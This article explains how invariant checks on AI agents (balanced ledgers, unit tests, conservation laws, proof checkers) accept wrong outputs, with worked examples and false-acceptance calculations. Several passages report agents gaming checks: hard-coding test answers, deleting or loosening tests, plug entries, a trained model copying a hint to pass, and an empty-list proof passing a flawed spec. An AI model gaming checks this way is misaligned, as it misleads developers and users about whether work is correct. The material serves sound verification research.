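# Invariant checks on AI agents: how often outputs pass them and are still wrong

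## Invariant checks and how they are used on AI agents

An invariant check is an automatic test for a property that every correct piece of work must have. In correct books, debits equal credits, and a correct simulation of a sealed tank ends with as much water as it started with. Businesses and researchers use these checks on AI agents, which are AI models that use tools (files, ledgers, code, simulators) over many steps to complete a task. The checks are easy to run and catch many errors, but they also let some wrong work through.

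Suppose an agent keeps the books of a small factory that pays $40,000 for machine repairs. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction as debits to some accounts and credits to others, and the total debits must equal the total credits. The agent debits $40,000 to Equipment and credits $40,000 to Cash. The accounting software checks that the totals match and accepts the entry.

The entry is still wrong. Under the International Accounting Standards Board's *International Accounting Standard 16 Property, Plant and Equipment*, a company charges day-to-day repairs and maintenance against profit as it incurs them, and does not add them to the value of the asset. The debit belonged in Repairs Expense. If the factory spreads the cost of equipment over ten years, this year's accounts will include $4,000 of the bill as an expense instead of $40,000, and profit before tax will be $36,000 too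 high. The balance check could not catch this error because the right and wrong entries have the same amounts on the same sides and differ only in the account debited.

Equality of debits and credits is an *invariant*, a property that every correct entry has but wrong entries may also have. A *guard* is an automatic check that an agent's output or action must pass before it is accepted or carried out. The *specification* is the full statement of what the output should do or show, and a check tests only part of it. A *false acceptance* is a wrong output that passes the check, like the repair entry, and a *false rejection* is a correct output that fails it.

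Every correct output satisfies the invariant, so failing the check proves an error. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for correctness, because incorrect outputs can pass too, and those that do may far outnumber the correct ones.

A check that exactly implements a true invariant never rejects a correct output, but some checks test properties that aren't invariants. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026), for example, tested whether AI models could reproduce the journal entries that real organizations had posted for crypto transactions. Some of the checks that a model had to pass required the same structure as the recorded entry, so a model that merged two postings into one of the same net amount could fail even though its accounting was right. That structure was not an invariant, because correct entries need not have it.

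### Four families of check

**Accounting identities** compare totals that must agree. For a single transfer, *TokenBank* (2026), a design for financial infrastructure for AI services, gives the condition as an equation:

sum of credits − sum of debits = 0

A trial balance applies the same comparison to the whole ledger. It reliably detects one-sided entries, amounts that differ between the two sides, and balances in the wrong column. The textbook publisher OpenStax gives an example with debits of $33,900 and credits of $34,100. Half the $200 difference is $100, which is exactly the amount of dividends listed as a credit instead of a debit. Moving them brings both columns to $34,000. A debit to the wrong account, however, leaves the totals equal, and AccountingCoach's *Definition of a Trial Balance* illustrates this with a mistaken debit to Equipment. This matters for agents because Khattab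 and colleagues found that models usually get the amounts right but often choose the wrong account. False accounts that satisfy every accounting equation are called *identity-consistent*.

**Type checkers** compare the kind of value that one part of a program supplies with the kind that the next part accepts, usually before the program runs. They reject text where a number is required, or a function call with a missing argument. They can check an agent's tool calls in the same way. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a design for guarding trading agents, gives the example of a call to trade 50,000 units of Apple stock at the market price. A type checker can confirm that 50,000 is a whole number, but not that the firm ought to make the trade. Proof checkers such as Lean 4, which that design uses, can check much more because their types can express whole mathematical statements. Compliance officers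 write a rule in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the day's available capital, and an AI system translates it into Lean, so the guarantee depends on the quality of both the rule and the translation.

**Unit tests** run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They catch crashes and wrong answers on those inputs, including ones that later changes introduce. But people or other programs write the tests, and nothing ensures that a test expresses an invariant. Alibaba's Qwen Team describes this problem in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team builds coding tasks from real changes on GitHub and keeps a test suite only if it fails on the code before the fix and passes on the code after it. Some suites that passed this filter tested functions unrelated to the task. Others had a typo from the original code as the expected output, so a correctly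 spelled solution would fail.

**Conservation laws** compare what enters a region, what leaves it and how much its contents change:

inflow − outflow − change in contents = residual

The *residual* is the amount by which measured or reported values miss an equation they should satisfy. Rounding keeps it from being exactly zero in a simulation, so the builder sets a tolerance. *AutoMOOSE* (2026), a system of agents for materials simulation, used a residual test on a model of an iron-chromium alloy separating into two phases, and also tested that free energy was dissipating as physics requires. These checks detect leaks at a boundary and flows with the wrong sign. They do not determine how fast a process runs, because the equation balances at any rate as long as the same rate appears on both sides.

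These gaps don't justify replacing the checks with another model's general opinion. *CFD Forge* (2026), a system for automated fluid simulation, gave a language model the evidence from faulty runs but not the check results. The model proposed accepting 12 of 13 detectable planted faults.

### A runtime invariant in online banking

In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, a case study from IBM Research, Farchi (2026) had ChatGPT write a simulated banking service in which transfers must conserve money. Three users own six accounts with random opening balances, and at every step the program picks a transfer at random. If the source account holds enough, an amount f moves to the target account; otherwise nothing happens. The invariant is that the sum of all balances stays constant. The proof is that a successful transfer changes the sum by −f + f = 0 and a refused one changes nothing. The program sums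 the balances before and after each transfer and asserts that the two totals are equal.

Adding scheduled and recurring transfers increased the generated code from 106 lines to 265, but the invariant and its proof stayed the same, because a scheduled transfer is an ordinary transfer once it falls due. The assertion held in every run. Farchi notes that fees or interest would need a different equation. A bank that kept the old equation would reject correct transactions.

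Farchi describes the assertion as "necessary but not sufficient" because an invariant that never fails may never have been tested on the transfers that could break it. The study therefore distinguishes "never violated" from "covered". Coverage requires a check around every transfer, both successful and refused transfers of each type, a variety of users and accounts, scheduled transfers from entry to execution, and at least one step with several transfers. The simulation met all these conditions.

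A different gap appeared when ChatGPT rewrote the specification in Z, a formal notation. The new version omitted the requirement that the source account belong to the user named as the sender, so its rules permitted debiting one customer's account in another's name. The proof did not expose the omission because money is conserved regardless of who owns it. Farchi found the omission by reading the rules. The study is a demonstration by one author, who also judged whether the program was correct, mostly from its logs. The proof covers the specification but not the generated code.

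### Where a check can sit

The same equation can have quite different effects depending on its place in the agent's work.

A *gate* evaluates a proposed action before it happens. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for enforcing rules on agents, puts strict prohibitions at the gate whenever the current state and the proposed action are enough to decide them, because a check that runs after a payment cannot stop it. A gate can have more than two outcomes. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed a framework for agents in finance under which the guard denies an action, escalates it, executes it automatically or only observes it (Rajah & Tann Asia, *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*). The proposal is not regulatory guidance, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

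A gate can catch only violations of the rules on its list. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, imagine a rule that an agent should reply to ABC after reading an email from ABC. An agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then replies has obeyed the rule. One remedy they propose is to forbid every action that is not on a permitted list.

A check can also give an agent feedback on what failed so that it can try again. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked models to turn bundles of invoices, contracts and bank statements into journal entries and a balance sheet. Their software replayed each model's entries, compared the resulting balance sheet with the one the model had reported, and returned the differences (for example, current assets $2,800 too low) without revealing any right answers. After one revision, exact accuracy of the reported balance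 sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three models.

But some bundles contained deliberate contradictions, and the right response to those was to flag the problem and produce no balance sheet. The rate of correct flags fell by 52 percentage points in one of the three models and by 17 in another; the third model's 13-point fall was within the noise. Tumpati and colleagues attribute this to the list of differences, which they say steers the model towards reconciling the figures when it should doubt the documents. A gate has the same side effect if the agent can see the reason for a refusal and is allowed to try again.

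A check used as a *training reward* affects how the model behaves afterwards. In reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, developers run the unit tests on an attempted fix and reward a pass. A false acceptance therefore reinforces a mistake, and a false rejection teaches the model to avoid something correct.

The last place to run a check is after the agent has acted, in a *monitor*. A monitor cannot undo the action it examines, but it can block the next one. Some properties can only be checked afterwards, such as the trial balance at the end of a month. A monitor can also examine how the agent worked, which a check on the finished output does not cover. For example, the Qwen Team logged commands, network access and file edits during training to find agents that had looked up the answer.

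*Optimization pressure* is anything that favours outputs that pass the check: training on it, retrying until an output passes, or picking the best-scoring of many tries. A check used once as a gate applies little of this pressure. The pressure is useful where the check and the specification agree, and its strength varies with the method. Tumpati and colleagues tried two methods on 45 records in which a model's entries were right but its reported balance sheet was wrong. Using the ledger to choose among three drafts repaired 28.9% of the records, and one round of feedback repaired 84.4%. Where the check and the specification differ, the pressure favours whatever passes, right or wrong. *The Verification Horizon* reports that in a training run without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high while the share of attempts that passed without suspicious shortcuts fell sharply.

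### Three ways to pass while wrong

Wrong outputs commonly pass a check because the agent attempts the task and makes an honest mistake that the check doesn't cover. The repair bill is one example. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026), on agents that set up physics simulations, describes a similar mistake in which an allowed material is assigned to the wrong region of the model.

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes a more persistent error in an AI-assisted simulation of a gas depositing a layer on a surface. An upside-down expression for gas density made the layer grow roughly 200 times too fast. The simulation still converged, the covered fraction of the surface stayed between 0 and 1 as it must, and mass balanced almost to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. When asked to validate its own equations, the agent answered each challenge with a more sophisticated wrong argument.

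An agent can also fit its work to a check it can see. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes the simplest form in software, in which the agent reads the expected answers in the test file and submits a program that returns them for the test inputs without computing anything. The bookkeeping equivalent is a *plug entry*, which records no real transaction and is made only so that two totals agree. A *held-out test*, which the agent never sees and which is used only to judge the finished work, will usually expose the hard-coded program because it has no stored answer for a new input.

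Interference goes further, with the agent changing the check or the material the check reads. It might delete a failing test, loosen an expected value or edit the script that runs the tests. In bookkeeping, it might alter the bank statement against which the software compares the ledger. The escalation study's policy forbids modifying, deleting or narrowing a test whatever the result, but reading the test files is not a violation. A held-out test also helps against interference, but only if the agent cannot access it.

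*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure by a route its designer did not intend. It includes fitted work and interference, but not honest error. *The Verification Horizon* treats it as a special case of false acceptance. That description fits hard-coded answers well, but it is a poorer fit for agents that searched for the original fix and copied it, as some did in the same study. A copied fix may be good code, in which case it should pass the tests. This is fine for someone who only needs the bug fixed, but the pass is misleading for a developer who is training the model or measuring what it can do, because the agent did not solve the problem.

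## Working out what a check cannot see

The builder of a check can often work out which wrong outputs it will accept before any agent has used it, by closely examining the check's rule and where its figures come from. Data on the mistakes agents make is needed only to estimate how often a wrong output will occur.

Software testers call the underlying difficulty the *oracle problem*. A *test oracle* is whatever decides whether a program's output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) gives the example of a leap-year function that answers "no" for 1900. Running the function is easy, but judging its answer requires knowing that a year divisible by 4 is a leap year unless it is divisible by 100 and not by 400. So "no" is right for 1900 but would be wrong for 2000. For much real software, nobody has written down a rule that settles every case. Testers then fall back on partial oracles, and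 *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, counts invariants among them.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle *sound* if it makes no false acceptances and *complete* if it makes no false rejections. An exact check of a true invariant is complete, but completeness is easy to achieve. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) points out that an oracle that accepts everything is also complete, and that oracles are rarely sound in practice.

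### Step 1: describe everything the check accepts

The first step is to write the check as a predicate, a condition that an output either satisfies or doesn't. The next step is to describe every output that satisfies it, including absurd ones.

Suppose a guard on the leap year function checks that every year reported as a leap year is divisible by 4. This is a true invariant. In any 400 consecutive years, 300 are not divisible by 4, and the guard accepts only "no" for these. It accepts either answer for the other 100, so 2^100 (about 10^30) different sets of answers pass, and only one of them is correct. A function that always answers "no" also passes.

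Many checks in accounting and engineering are linear equations, and for these, algebra describes the whole set. Put the figures in the output into a list x and write the check as Ax = b, where each row of the matrix A holds one equation. If x is the correct output and the agent reports x + d, then d is the list of its errors, and

A(x + d) = Ax + Ad = b + Ad

The check passes exactly when Ad = 0. The lists of errors d that satisfy this equation form the *null space* of A. The size of the errors makes no difference, because if d passes, so does a thousand times d. With n figures and r independent equations, the null space has n − r dimensions, so an agent can get n − r of the figures wrong in any way and still pass the check by choosing the rest accordingly.

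In a ledger with 50 accounts, with debits counted as positive and credits as negative, the balance check is a single equation that requires the 50 balances to add up to zero. Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (2000) write this equation as a row of ones in *Inferring Transactions from Financial Statements*. One equation on 50 numbers leaves 49 dimensions of error that the check can't detect.

Bookkeepers have long had names for these errors. *3.4 Verification of accounting records*, part of the exam board AQA's syllabus, lists six kinds that a trial balance does not reveal. The table applies them to the $40,000 repair bill, which should be entered as a debit to Repairs and a credit to Cash.

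| Kind of error | Example | Resulting errors in the balances |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Debit to the wrong type of account | Equipment +40,000, Repairs −40,000 |
| Commission | Debit to the wrong account of the right type | Vehicle Repairs +40,000, Repairs −40,000 |
| Original entry | $4,000 entered on both sides | Repairs −36,000, Cash +36,000 |
| Complete reversal | Debit and credit swapped | Repairs −80,000, Cash +80,000 |
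| Omission | No entry at all | Repairs −40,000, Cash +40,000 |
| Compensating | Two unrelated slips of $500 | Rent +500, Wages −500 |

Every row adds up to zero, which is why the check passes.

The same approach shows how many wrong versions of a single entry would pass the check. Liang (2026), in *Three Entropy Measures of Double-Entry Bookkeeping Graph Classification Structure*, defines a double-entry record as an ordered pair of different accounts together with an amount. With 50 accounts, there are 50 choices for the debit and 49 for the credit, which gives 50 × 49 = 2,450 ways to record a payment of $40,000. All of them balance, so if one is right, 2,449 wrong ones also pass. The check tests only whether the debit and credit amounts match, so software that takes a single amount for both accounts cannot produce an entry that fails. This is a serious weakness in a check on AI bookkeepers,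 because Khattab and colleagues often saw models choose the wrong account.

The count measures what the check fails to rule out, not how likely each mistake is. It is still useful for comparing checks. For example, a rule that every payment from the bank must credit the bank account would cut the 2,450 possibilities to 49.

More equations shrink the null space but may not eliminate it. Suppose a guard compares every closing balance with the correct one. In an example from Arya and colleagues, a firm buys inventory for $8 and plant for $9, and adds $1 of the plant's depreciation to the cost of its inventory. If those figures were $7, $10 and $2 instead, every closing balance would be the same. This change lies in the null space of the matrix that turns transactions into balances. *Accounting as a communication channel* (2018) says that this component "disappears". An agent graded only on its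 balance sheet could therefore pass with the wrong transactions.

A stricter check compares each balance with the transactions that should have produced it. Arya, Fellingham and colleagues illustrate this in *Double Entry Bookkeeping and Error Correction* (1996) with a firm that issues $100 of stock, buys equipment for $80, makes cash sales of $30 and records depreciation of $20. It should have $50 in cash and $80 of equipment. If the books show $40 and $90 instead, debits and credits both still total $150, so the trial balance passes. The stricter check shows that cash is $10 too low and equipment $10 too high for the recorded transactions.

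Arya and colleagues prove that this comparison detects any one or two wrong numbers, and can locate and correct a single one. The proof requires that no two kinds of transaction use the same pair of accounts. If a firm records both cash sales and issues of stock as changes to cash and a single equity account, the comparison will miss a $200 overstatement of one combined with a $200 understatement of the other. It would detect these errors if the firm kept separate accounts for sales and capital stock.

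Three wrong numbers can get through even then. Overstate a credit sale by $10, along with both Sales and Accounts Receivable, and everything agrees.

### Step 2: ask who supplies each side of the equation

Whether that last error is a real danger depends on who writes the list of transactions. The comparison passes whenever the errors in the balances are what the errors in the transactions would produce. An agent that writes both the transactions and the balances can therefore invent amounts, post them properly and pass. If the amounts come from the bank and the agent can't alter them, the transactions contain no errors, so only correct balances pass.

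Comparison with bank data doesn't catch every error, because it also depends on payments being recorded in the right ledger accounts. A bank statement shows that $40,000 was paid, but not whether it was for a repair or a new machine.

The balance equation is especially easy to satisfy when the agent can post a plug entry. Arya and colleagues note that the balances of all accounts but one determine the last. If debits exceed credits by $1,300 across 49 of 50 accounts, a $1,300 credit to the fiftieth makes the books balance, whatever caused the difference. Bookkeepers do this openly with a *suspense account*, which a Sultan Chand textbook describes as an account opened to make the trial balance agree temporarily. Anyone who sees that label knows that someone still has to find the error. A guard can require the suspense account to be empty at the end of the month, but an agent can still put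 the same $1,300 in Other Income.

A plug can also be a calculated figure. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) built a test of error detection from the filings of 43 large US companies. Where a filing gave no figure for total liabilities, Panda calculated it as assets minus equity. This was reasonable because the test needed consistent statements in which to plant errors. In a guard, the same shortcut would disable the check. Suppose a company has assets of $900 million and equity of $300 million, and the agent misreads the assets as $990 million. It then calculates liabilities as $690 million when they are really $600 million, and assets still equal liabilities plus equity. The identity holds by construction, so a pass rules out, at most, an error in the subtraction.

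Code has the same problem when a model writes both a program and its tests. If a model treats every fourth year as a leap year, its function will return "yes" for 1900, which was not a leap year, and its test may well expect "yes" too. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that a newly generated test can share the misreading that produced a faulty fix. They also describe a case from earlier work on automatic repair in which the software being fixed was the PHP interpreter, and the test setup used the modified interpreter to help judge its own tests.

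Even a held-out test can be based on the same misunderstanding as the work it checks. A builder therefore has to ask both whether the agent could see or change the expected answers and where those answers came from. Wu and colleagues separate these questions for the same reason, and advise against using "independent validation" as a single label for both.

### Step 3: ask whether the checks together are sufficient

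Some sets of checks leave no gap. Sorting a list of numbers is the standard example. On its own, the condition "the output is in order" leaves a gap, because it accepts an empty list for any input and accepts 1, 2, 3 as the sorted version of 40, 7, 12.

If the check also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, any output that passes is correct, because a collection of numbers has exactly one arrangement in ascending order. Without the counts, a wrong output could pass. For the input 4, 1, 4, the output 1, 1, 4 is in order, has the right length and contains the same distinct numbers.

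A condition can seem to cover what a check misses and still not cover it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests whether AI models can write programs along with proofs that they meet a specification, includes a task to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required the result to be in order. It also required that a number be in the result exactly when it was in the input and appeared once *in the result*. The model returned an empty list for every input, and the proof checker accepted its proof. An empty list is in order, and it meets the second requirement because no number is in it and no number appears in it once.

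That specification accepts any selection of distinct numbers from the input, as long as they are in order. For the input 5, 3, 5, 2 there are eight such lists, including the empty one, and only 2, 3, 5 is right. Removing the circular reference would fix this. The specification would then require that a number is in the result exactly when it is in the input, and that no number appears twice. Trying a few trivial outputs by hand, such as an empty list, a copy of the input or a row of zeros, is an easy way to find this kind of gap.

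A check can be sufficient without repeating the work it checks. UC Davis' *Lecture 11* describes a fast way to compare the contents of two lists. The method turns the input a1, …, aN into the polynomial (x − a1)(x − a2)…(x − aN), does the same for the output, and compares the two polynomials' values at a random point. Lists that contain the same numbers the same number of times give the same polynomial. If two lists of equal length differ, their polynomials agree at no more than N − 1 points. With 1,000 numbers and a point chosen from a million, the chance of a false acceptance is below 0.1%, and three independent points bring it below one in a billion.

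The lecture also covers a check for when an agent claims that the product of two matrices A and B is C. The guard picks a random list of numbers r and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. A wrong C passes only if multiplying its error, AB − C, by r gives all zeros. With exact arithmetic, a correct product always passes, and according to UC Davis, the chance of missing a wrong one is at most one divided by the number of values that each random number can take. The guard must choose r after the agent submits its answer, since an agent that knew r could construct a wrong C that passes.

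False acceptance therefore depends on the particular check and is not inevitable. Sorting and matrix multiplication allow sufficient checks because correctness depends only on the input and the output, and the guard can read both. Bookkeeping is harder because whether $40,000 was a repair, for example, depends on what the mechanics did to the machine, and equations on the ledger cannot determine that.

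Extra checks still help when full sufficiency cannot be achieved. Staats and colleagues show that adding assertions to an oracle never reduces its power to find faults. The builder can add checks one at a time and work out what each excludes, as with the rule that cut 2,450 entries to 49.

### Step 4: plant faults where the set is too complex to describe

Nobody can list every program that passes a suite of 300 unit tests. The alternative is to put deliberate errors into correct work and count how many the check catches. In software this is called *mutation testing*. *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing* (Cummings, 2019) credits DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward with proposing it in 1978. Each altered program is a *mutant*, and the tests "kill" it if at least one of them fails on it.

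The mutation score is

faults caught ÷ non-equivalent faults planted

An *equivalent mutant* is a change that doesn't affect what the program does. The table shows the results for five mutants of a function that returns the larger of two numbers (if a > b, return a; otherwise return b). The original tests check that the function returns 5 for the inputs 2 and 5, and 4 for the inputs 4 and 4. The table also includes a further test that the builder might add, and wrong answers are in bold.

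| Planted change | Inputs 2, 5 | Inputs 4, 4 | Added test: inputs 7, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the correct function) | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| a > b becomes a < b | **2** | 4 | **3** |
| a > b becomes a = b | 5 | 4 | **3** |
| "return a" becomes "return b" | 5 | 4 | **3** |
| "return b" becomes "return a" | **2** | 4 | 7 |
| a > b becomes a ≥ b | 5 | 4 | 7 |

The change to a ≥ b is equivalent, because it matters only when the numbers are the same, and then either one is the right answer. That leaves four real faults, of which the original tests catch two, for a score of 50%. The other two go wrong only when the first number is larger, a case the original tests do not include. Adding that case raises the score to 100%.

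Equivalent mutants are easy to recognise in a function this small, but the general problem is undecidable, meaning no procedure can give the answer for every program. *Mutant reduction evaluation* (2021) therefore leaves them in the count, which makes scores lower than they should be. The improved tests above would score four out of five, or 80%, even though there is no real fault left to catch. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) notes that equivalent mutants usually make a raw score of 100% impossible. A person has to inspect the surviving mutants, which is often the most useful part of the exercise.

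The same method works on a ledger, but the score depends heavily on which errors the builder plants. Besides the six kinds of error that a trial balance misses, AQA lists four that it can reveal, such as posting unequal amounts. If the builder plants ten errors of each kind, the balance check should catch about 40% of them. The score would be 100% with only the detectable kinds and zero with only the others, so a score for each kind of error is much more informative than a single total. Panda labels each planted error by type and varies its size from 0.5% to 20% of the true figure.

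Panda excludes planted errors from the main results when the altered line was not shown to the model, since the model had no way to find them. That is fair when comparing models, but the builder of a guard should count errors in figures the guard never reads, because a wrong figure that passes unchecked is a false acceptance. Unlike an equivalent mutant, it contains an error.

The values a check looks at can matter more than the number of tests. Staats and colleagues give the example of a program that should output, at each step, the number it received one step earlier, but mistakenly stores double that number. Running every possible one-step test never catches the fault if the check looks only at the output, because the program has not yet output the doubled number. If the check also looks at the stored value, the same set of tests always catches the fault. A single random two-step test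 catches it 99% of the time from the output alone.

Planting faults is also a good way to test checks written by an AI model. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) asked models to write postconditions, which are conditions that must hold when a function finishes. The researchers inspected 50 cases in which conditions written by GPT-5 or Claude 4.5 accepted the correct program but missed a planted fault. In 78% of these cases, the conditions constrained the return value too loosely, often testing only its type, a rough range or a special case. More than a third of the missed cases involved a simple value such as a single number, so complicated outputs were not the main cause.

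Mutation testing depends on the assumption that small planted faults can stand in for real ones. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, assume a competent programmer whose program is "close" to correct even when it is wrong. The *coupling effect* is the further assumption that tests which catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) stresses that a mutant is worth catching only if it is coupled to real faults. The system it describes shows developers at most one mutant per line of code, because evaluating all of them would take too many resources.

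The assumption that a program is nearly correct suits honest mistakes better than work produced under optimization pressure. A program that returns stored answers to the visible tests, or a function that always returns an empty list, is more than a small mistake away from the correct version. Researchers now use mutants to strengthen the tests that judge coding agents, but a builder who expects an agent to aim at passing the check should also plant these cruder failures, along with plug entries and invented transactions that post correctly.

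## Estimating how often a passing output is wrong

Planting faults gives an estimate of the share of wrong outputs a check catches. Someone who receives a passing output needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, which depends on both that share and how often the agent is right. The same check can therefore work well on one task and be almost useless on another.

### The basic calculation

The calculation uses three numbers:

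- a, the share of the agent's outputs that are right
- FA, the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that pass
- FR, the false rejection rate, which is the share of right outputs that fail

Suppose a guard rejects 80% of wrong outputs and 2% of right ones, so FA is 20% and FR is 2%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs on each of two tasks.

| | Easier task (agent right 70% of the time) | Hard task (agent right 5% of the time) |
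|---|---|---|
| Right outputs that pass | 686 of 700 | 49 of 50 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 60 of 300 | 190 of 950 |
| All passes | 746 | 239 |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 8.0% | 79.5% |

Bayes' theorem gives the general formula:

share of passes that are wrong = (1 − a) × FA ÷ [(1 − a) × FA + a × (1 − FR)]

A pass multiplies the odds that an output is wrong by FA ÷ (1 − FR), which is about 0.2 here. On the hard task, the odds start at 19 to 1 and are still almost 4 to 1 after a pass. For only 5% of passing outputs on that task to be wrong, the guard would have to stop 99.7% of wrong outputs.

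False rejections affect this share less. If the guard rejected half of all right outputs, the share of passing outputs that are wrong would rise from 8% to 15% on the easier task. Some real test suites are very strict. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked at coding tasks whose tests appeared to require details missing from the task description. When they relaxed those tests, 61% of 2,186 failed fixes passed, though passing a relaxed test does not prove that a fix is right.

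A builder can measure FA and FR by running the check on outputs already known to be right or wrong, as *VerifierBench* (2026) does with labels that it withholds from the check. *Veritas* (2026) used near-misses as its wrong outputs, in which an agent skips one required step or gets one value off by one. On one set of agent tasks, the official check caught an average of 53% of these near-misses and rejected no right answers. With an FA of 47% and an FR of 0, about 17% of passes would be wrong for an agent that is right 70% of the time. Like any figure based on planted faults, this is only a first estimate.

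### Accepting the first pass

Suppose the agent can try the hard task up to ten times, and the guard accepts the first output that passes. Assume the tries are independent, with the same chances each time. Each try has a 4.9% chance of producing a right output that passes, a 19% chance of producing a wrong one that passes, and a 76.1% chance of producing one that fails.

The chance that all ten tries fail the check is 0.761^10, or 6.5%. In the other 93.5% of cases the guard accepts an output, and 79.5% of accepted outputs are wrong. The user therefore gets a wrong output about 74% of the time and a right one about 19% of the time. A single try would give a wrong output 19% of the time and a right one 4.9% of the time, so retrying makes both outcomes about four times as common.

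The share of passes that are wrong stays at 79.5% here because every try has the same odds. When tasks vary in difficulty, passes on later tries are less reliable, because most easy tasks have already passed and a larger share of the remaining tasks are hard. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) model this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on short programming problems. The model gets 87% of its tries right on the easier 58% of problems and 13% right on the other 42%. The tests reject 75% of wrong programs and accept all correct ones. With these figures, 16% of first-try passes are wrong, compared with 42% of second-try passes and 58% of third-try passes.

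This limits how many retries are useful, even when computing is free. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, another try is worthwhile only while fewer than half of its passes would be wrong. In this example, that means stopping after two tries. Stroebl and colleagues found that when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they plotted. They also point out that retrying cannot raise a weak model's accuracy above the share of its passes that are right. If a stronger model's accuracy on a single try is higher than that share, no number of retries will make the weaker model as accurate.

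### When the agent learns from the check

Retries are rarely independent in practice, because the agent usually learns something about why it failed. It may then fix the real fault, which raises a, or fix only what the check tests, which raises FA. Suppose feedback doubles FA to 40% from the second try onwards and leaves a at 5%. After up to ten tries on the hard task, the user would get a wrong output 86% of the time instead of 74%, and a right one 14% of the time instead of 19%.

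In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write both fixes and tests for real software bugs. Of the 229 fixes that passed the model's own tests at the first attempt, 50 (22%) failed the held-out tests. The model then revised the fixes that had failed its own tests. After revision, 22 of them passed, but 14 of those (64%) failed the held-out tests.

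Some of that increase probably came from the remaining bugs being harder, as in the model of Stroebl and colleagues. When Ahmed and colleagues hid the tests and told the model only whether its fix had passed, 8 of the 14 newly passing fixes (57%) were still wrong. The numbers are too small to separate the effect of harder bugs from that of feedback.

Training on the check can have a much larger effect, because it changes the agent. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the check covered only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint earned the reward. The model started from a set of example answers in which about 43% of the wrong ones would pass. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, 99.4% of its answers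 passed and only 2.2% were right. More than 99% of its wrong answers now passed the same check, so FA depends on the agent as well as the check.

Moya and colleagues also work out when the share of wrong passes grows during training. Two effects add together:

- The more common wrong answers already are among the passes, the more strongly training reinforces them.
- Changes that favour right answers over failing ones may also favour shortcuts over right answers. This effect can go either way, and if it goes the other way it can cancel the first.

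Whether accuracy improves therefore depends on the share of passes that are wrong at the start. In one of their simulations, accuracy rose throughout when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

Training on a leaky check does not always do measurable harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks, rewarding some copies with about three tests per task and others with about 105 different tests. After 400 training steps, their scores on held-out tasks differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the rate of wrong passes had not increased with the weaker tests. Zhang's evidence suggests that training selected mistakes the model already made. There was also no ready-made shortcut like the hint in the digit task.

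Results can also vary between runs that differ only in their random seed. In one set of ten such runs in *hacktrace* (2026), seven ended with a pass rate of at least 90% on the visible tests but under 2% on all tests. Two ended up passing no tests, and one did not game the tests but passed few of them.

No one can tell from the pass rate alone which of these is happening. The guard in the first example passes 74.6% of outputs on the easier task. It would pass the same percentage if the agent were right only half the time and FA were 51%, but then 34% of passes would be wrong. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that, without outside information about correctness, even a complete record of the prompts, answers and verdicts from training is not enough to tell whether any accepted answer is wrong. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers in the digit task and used the results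 to correct the training, 95.2% of the model's answers were right.

### Picking the best of many candidates

An agent can also produce many candidates and submit the one with the highest score, such as the program that passes the most tests. Even without training, this favours candidates whose scores overstate their quality. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that even if each candidate's score is right on average, the highest score will be too high on average.

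The simplest version is *regressional* Goodhart, in which a score is the true quality plus random error. If both follow normal distributions with the same spread, half of any apparent gain is luck. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates will score about 3.5 above average, but its quality will be only about 1.8 above average, so choosing it still helps, but by less than its score suggests.

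*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect of stricter selection depends on how common extreme errors are. If errors are normally distributed, the link between score and quality weakens very slowly as selection gets stricter. If errors follow a power law, which makes extreme values much more common, the link can turn negative, so that higher scores go with worse results.

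A software exploit is a large error of this kind. Suppose each candidate has a 0.1% chance of containing an exploit that fakes a perfect score. The chance that at least one candidate contains it is about 10% among 100 candidates and 63% among 1,000. That candidate is then selected unless a genuine one also gets a perfect score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as selection gets stricter. They let a large scoring model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then picked the best of n answers according to a small model, and used the large one to find the true score. The change in the true score followed the formula

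gain = d × (α − β × d), where d² = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

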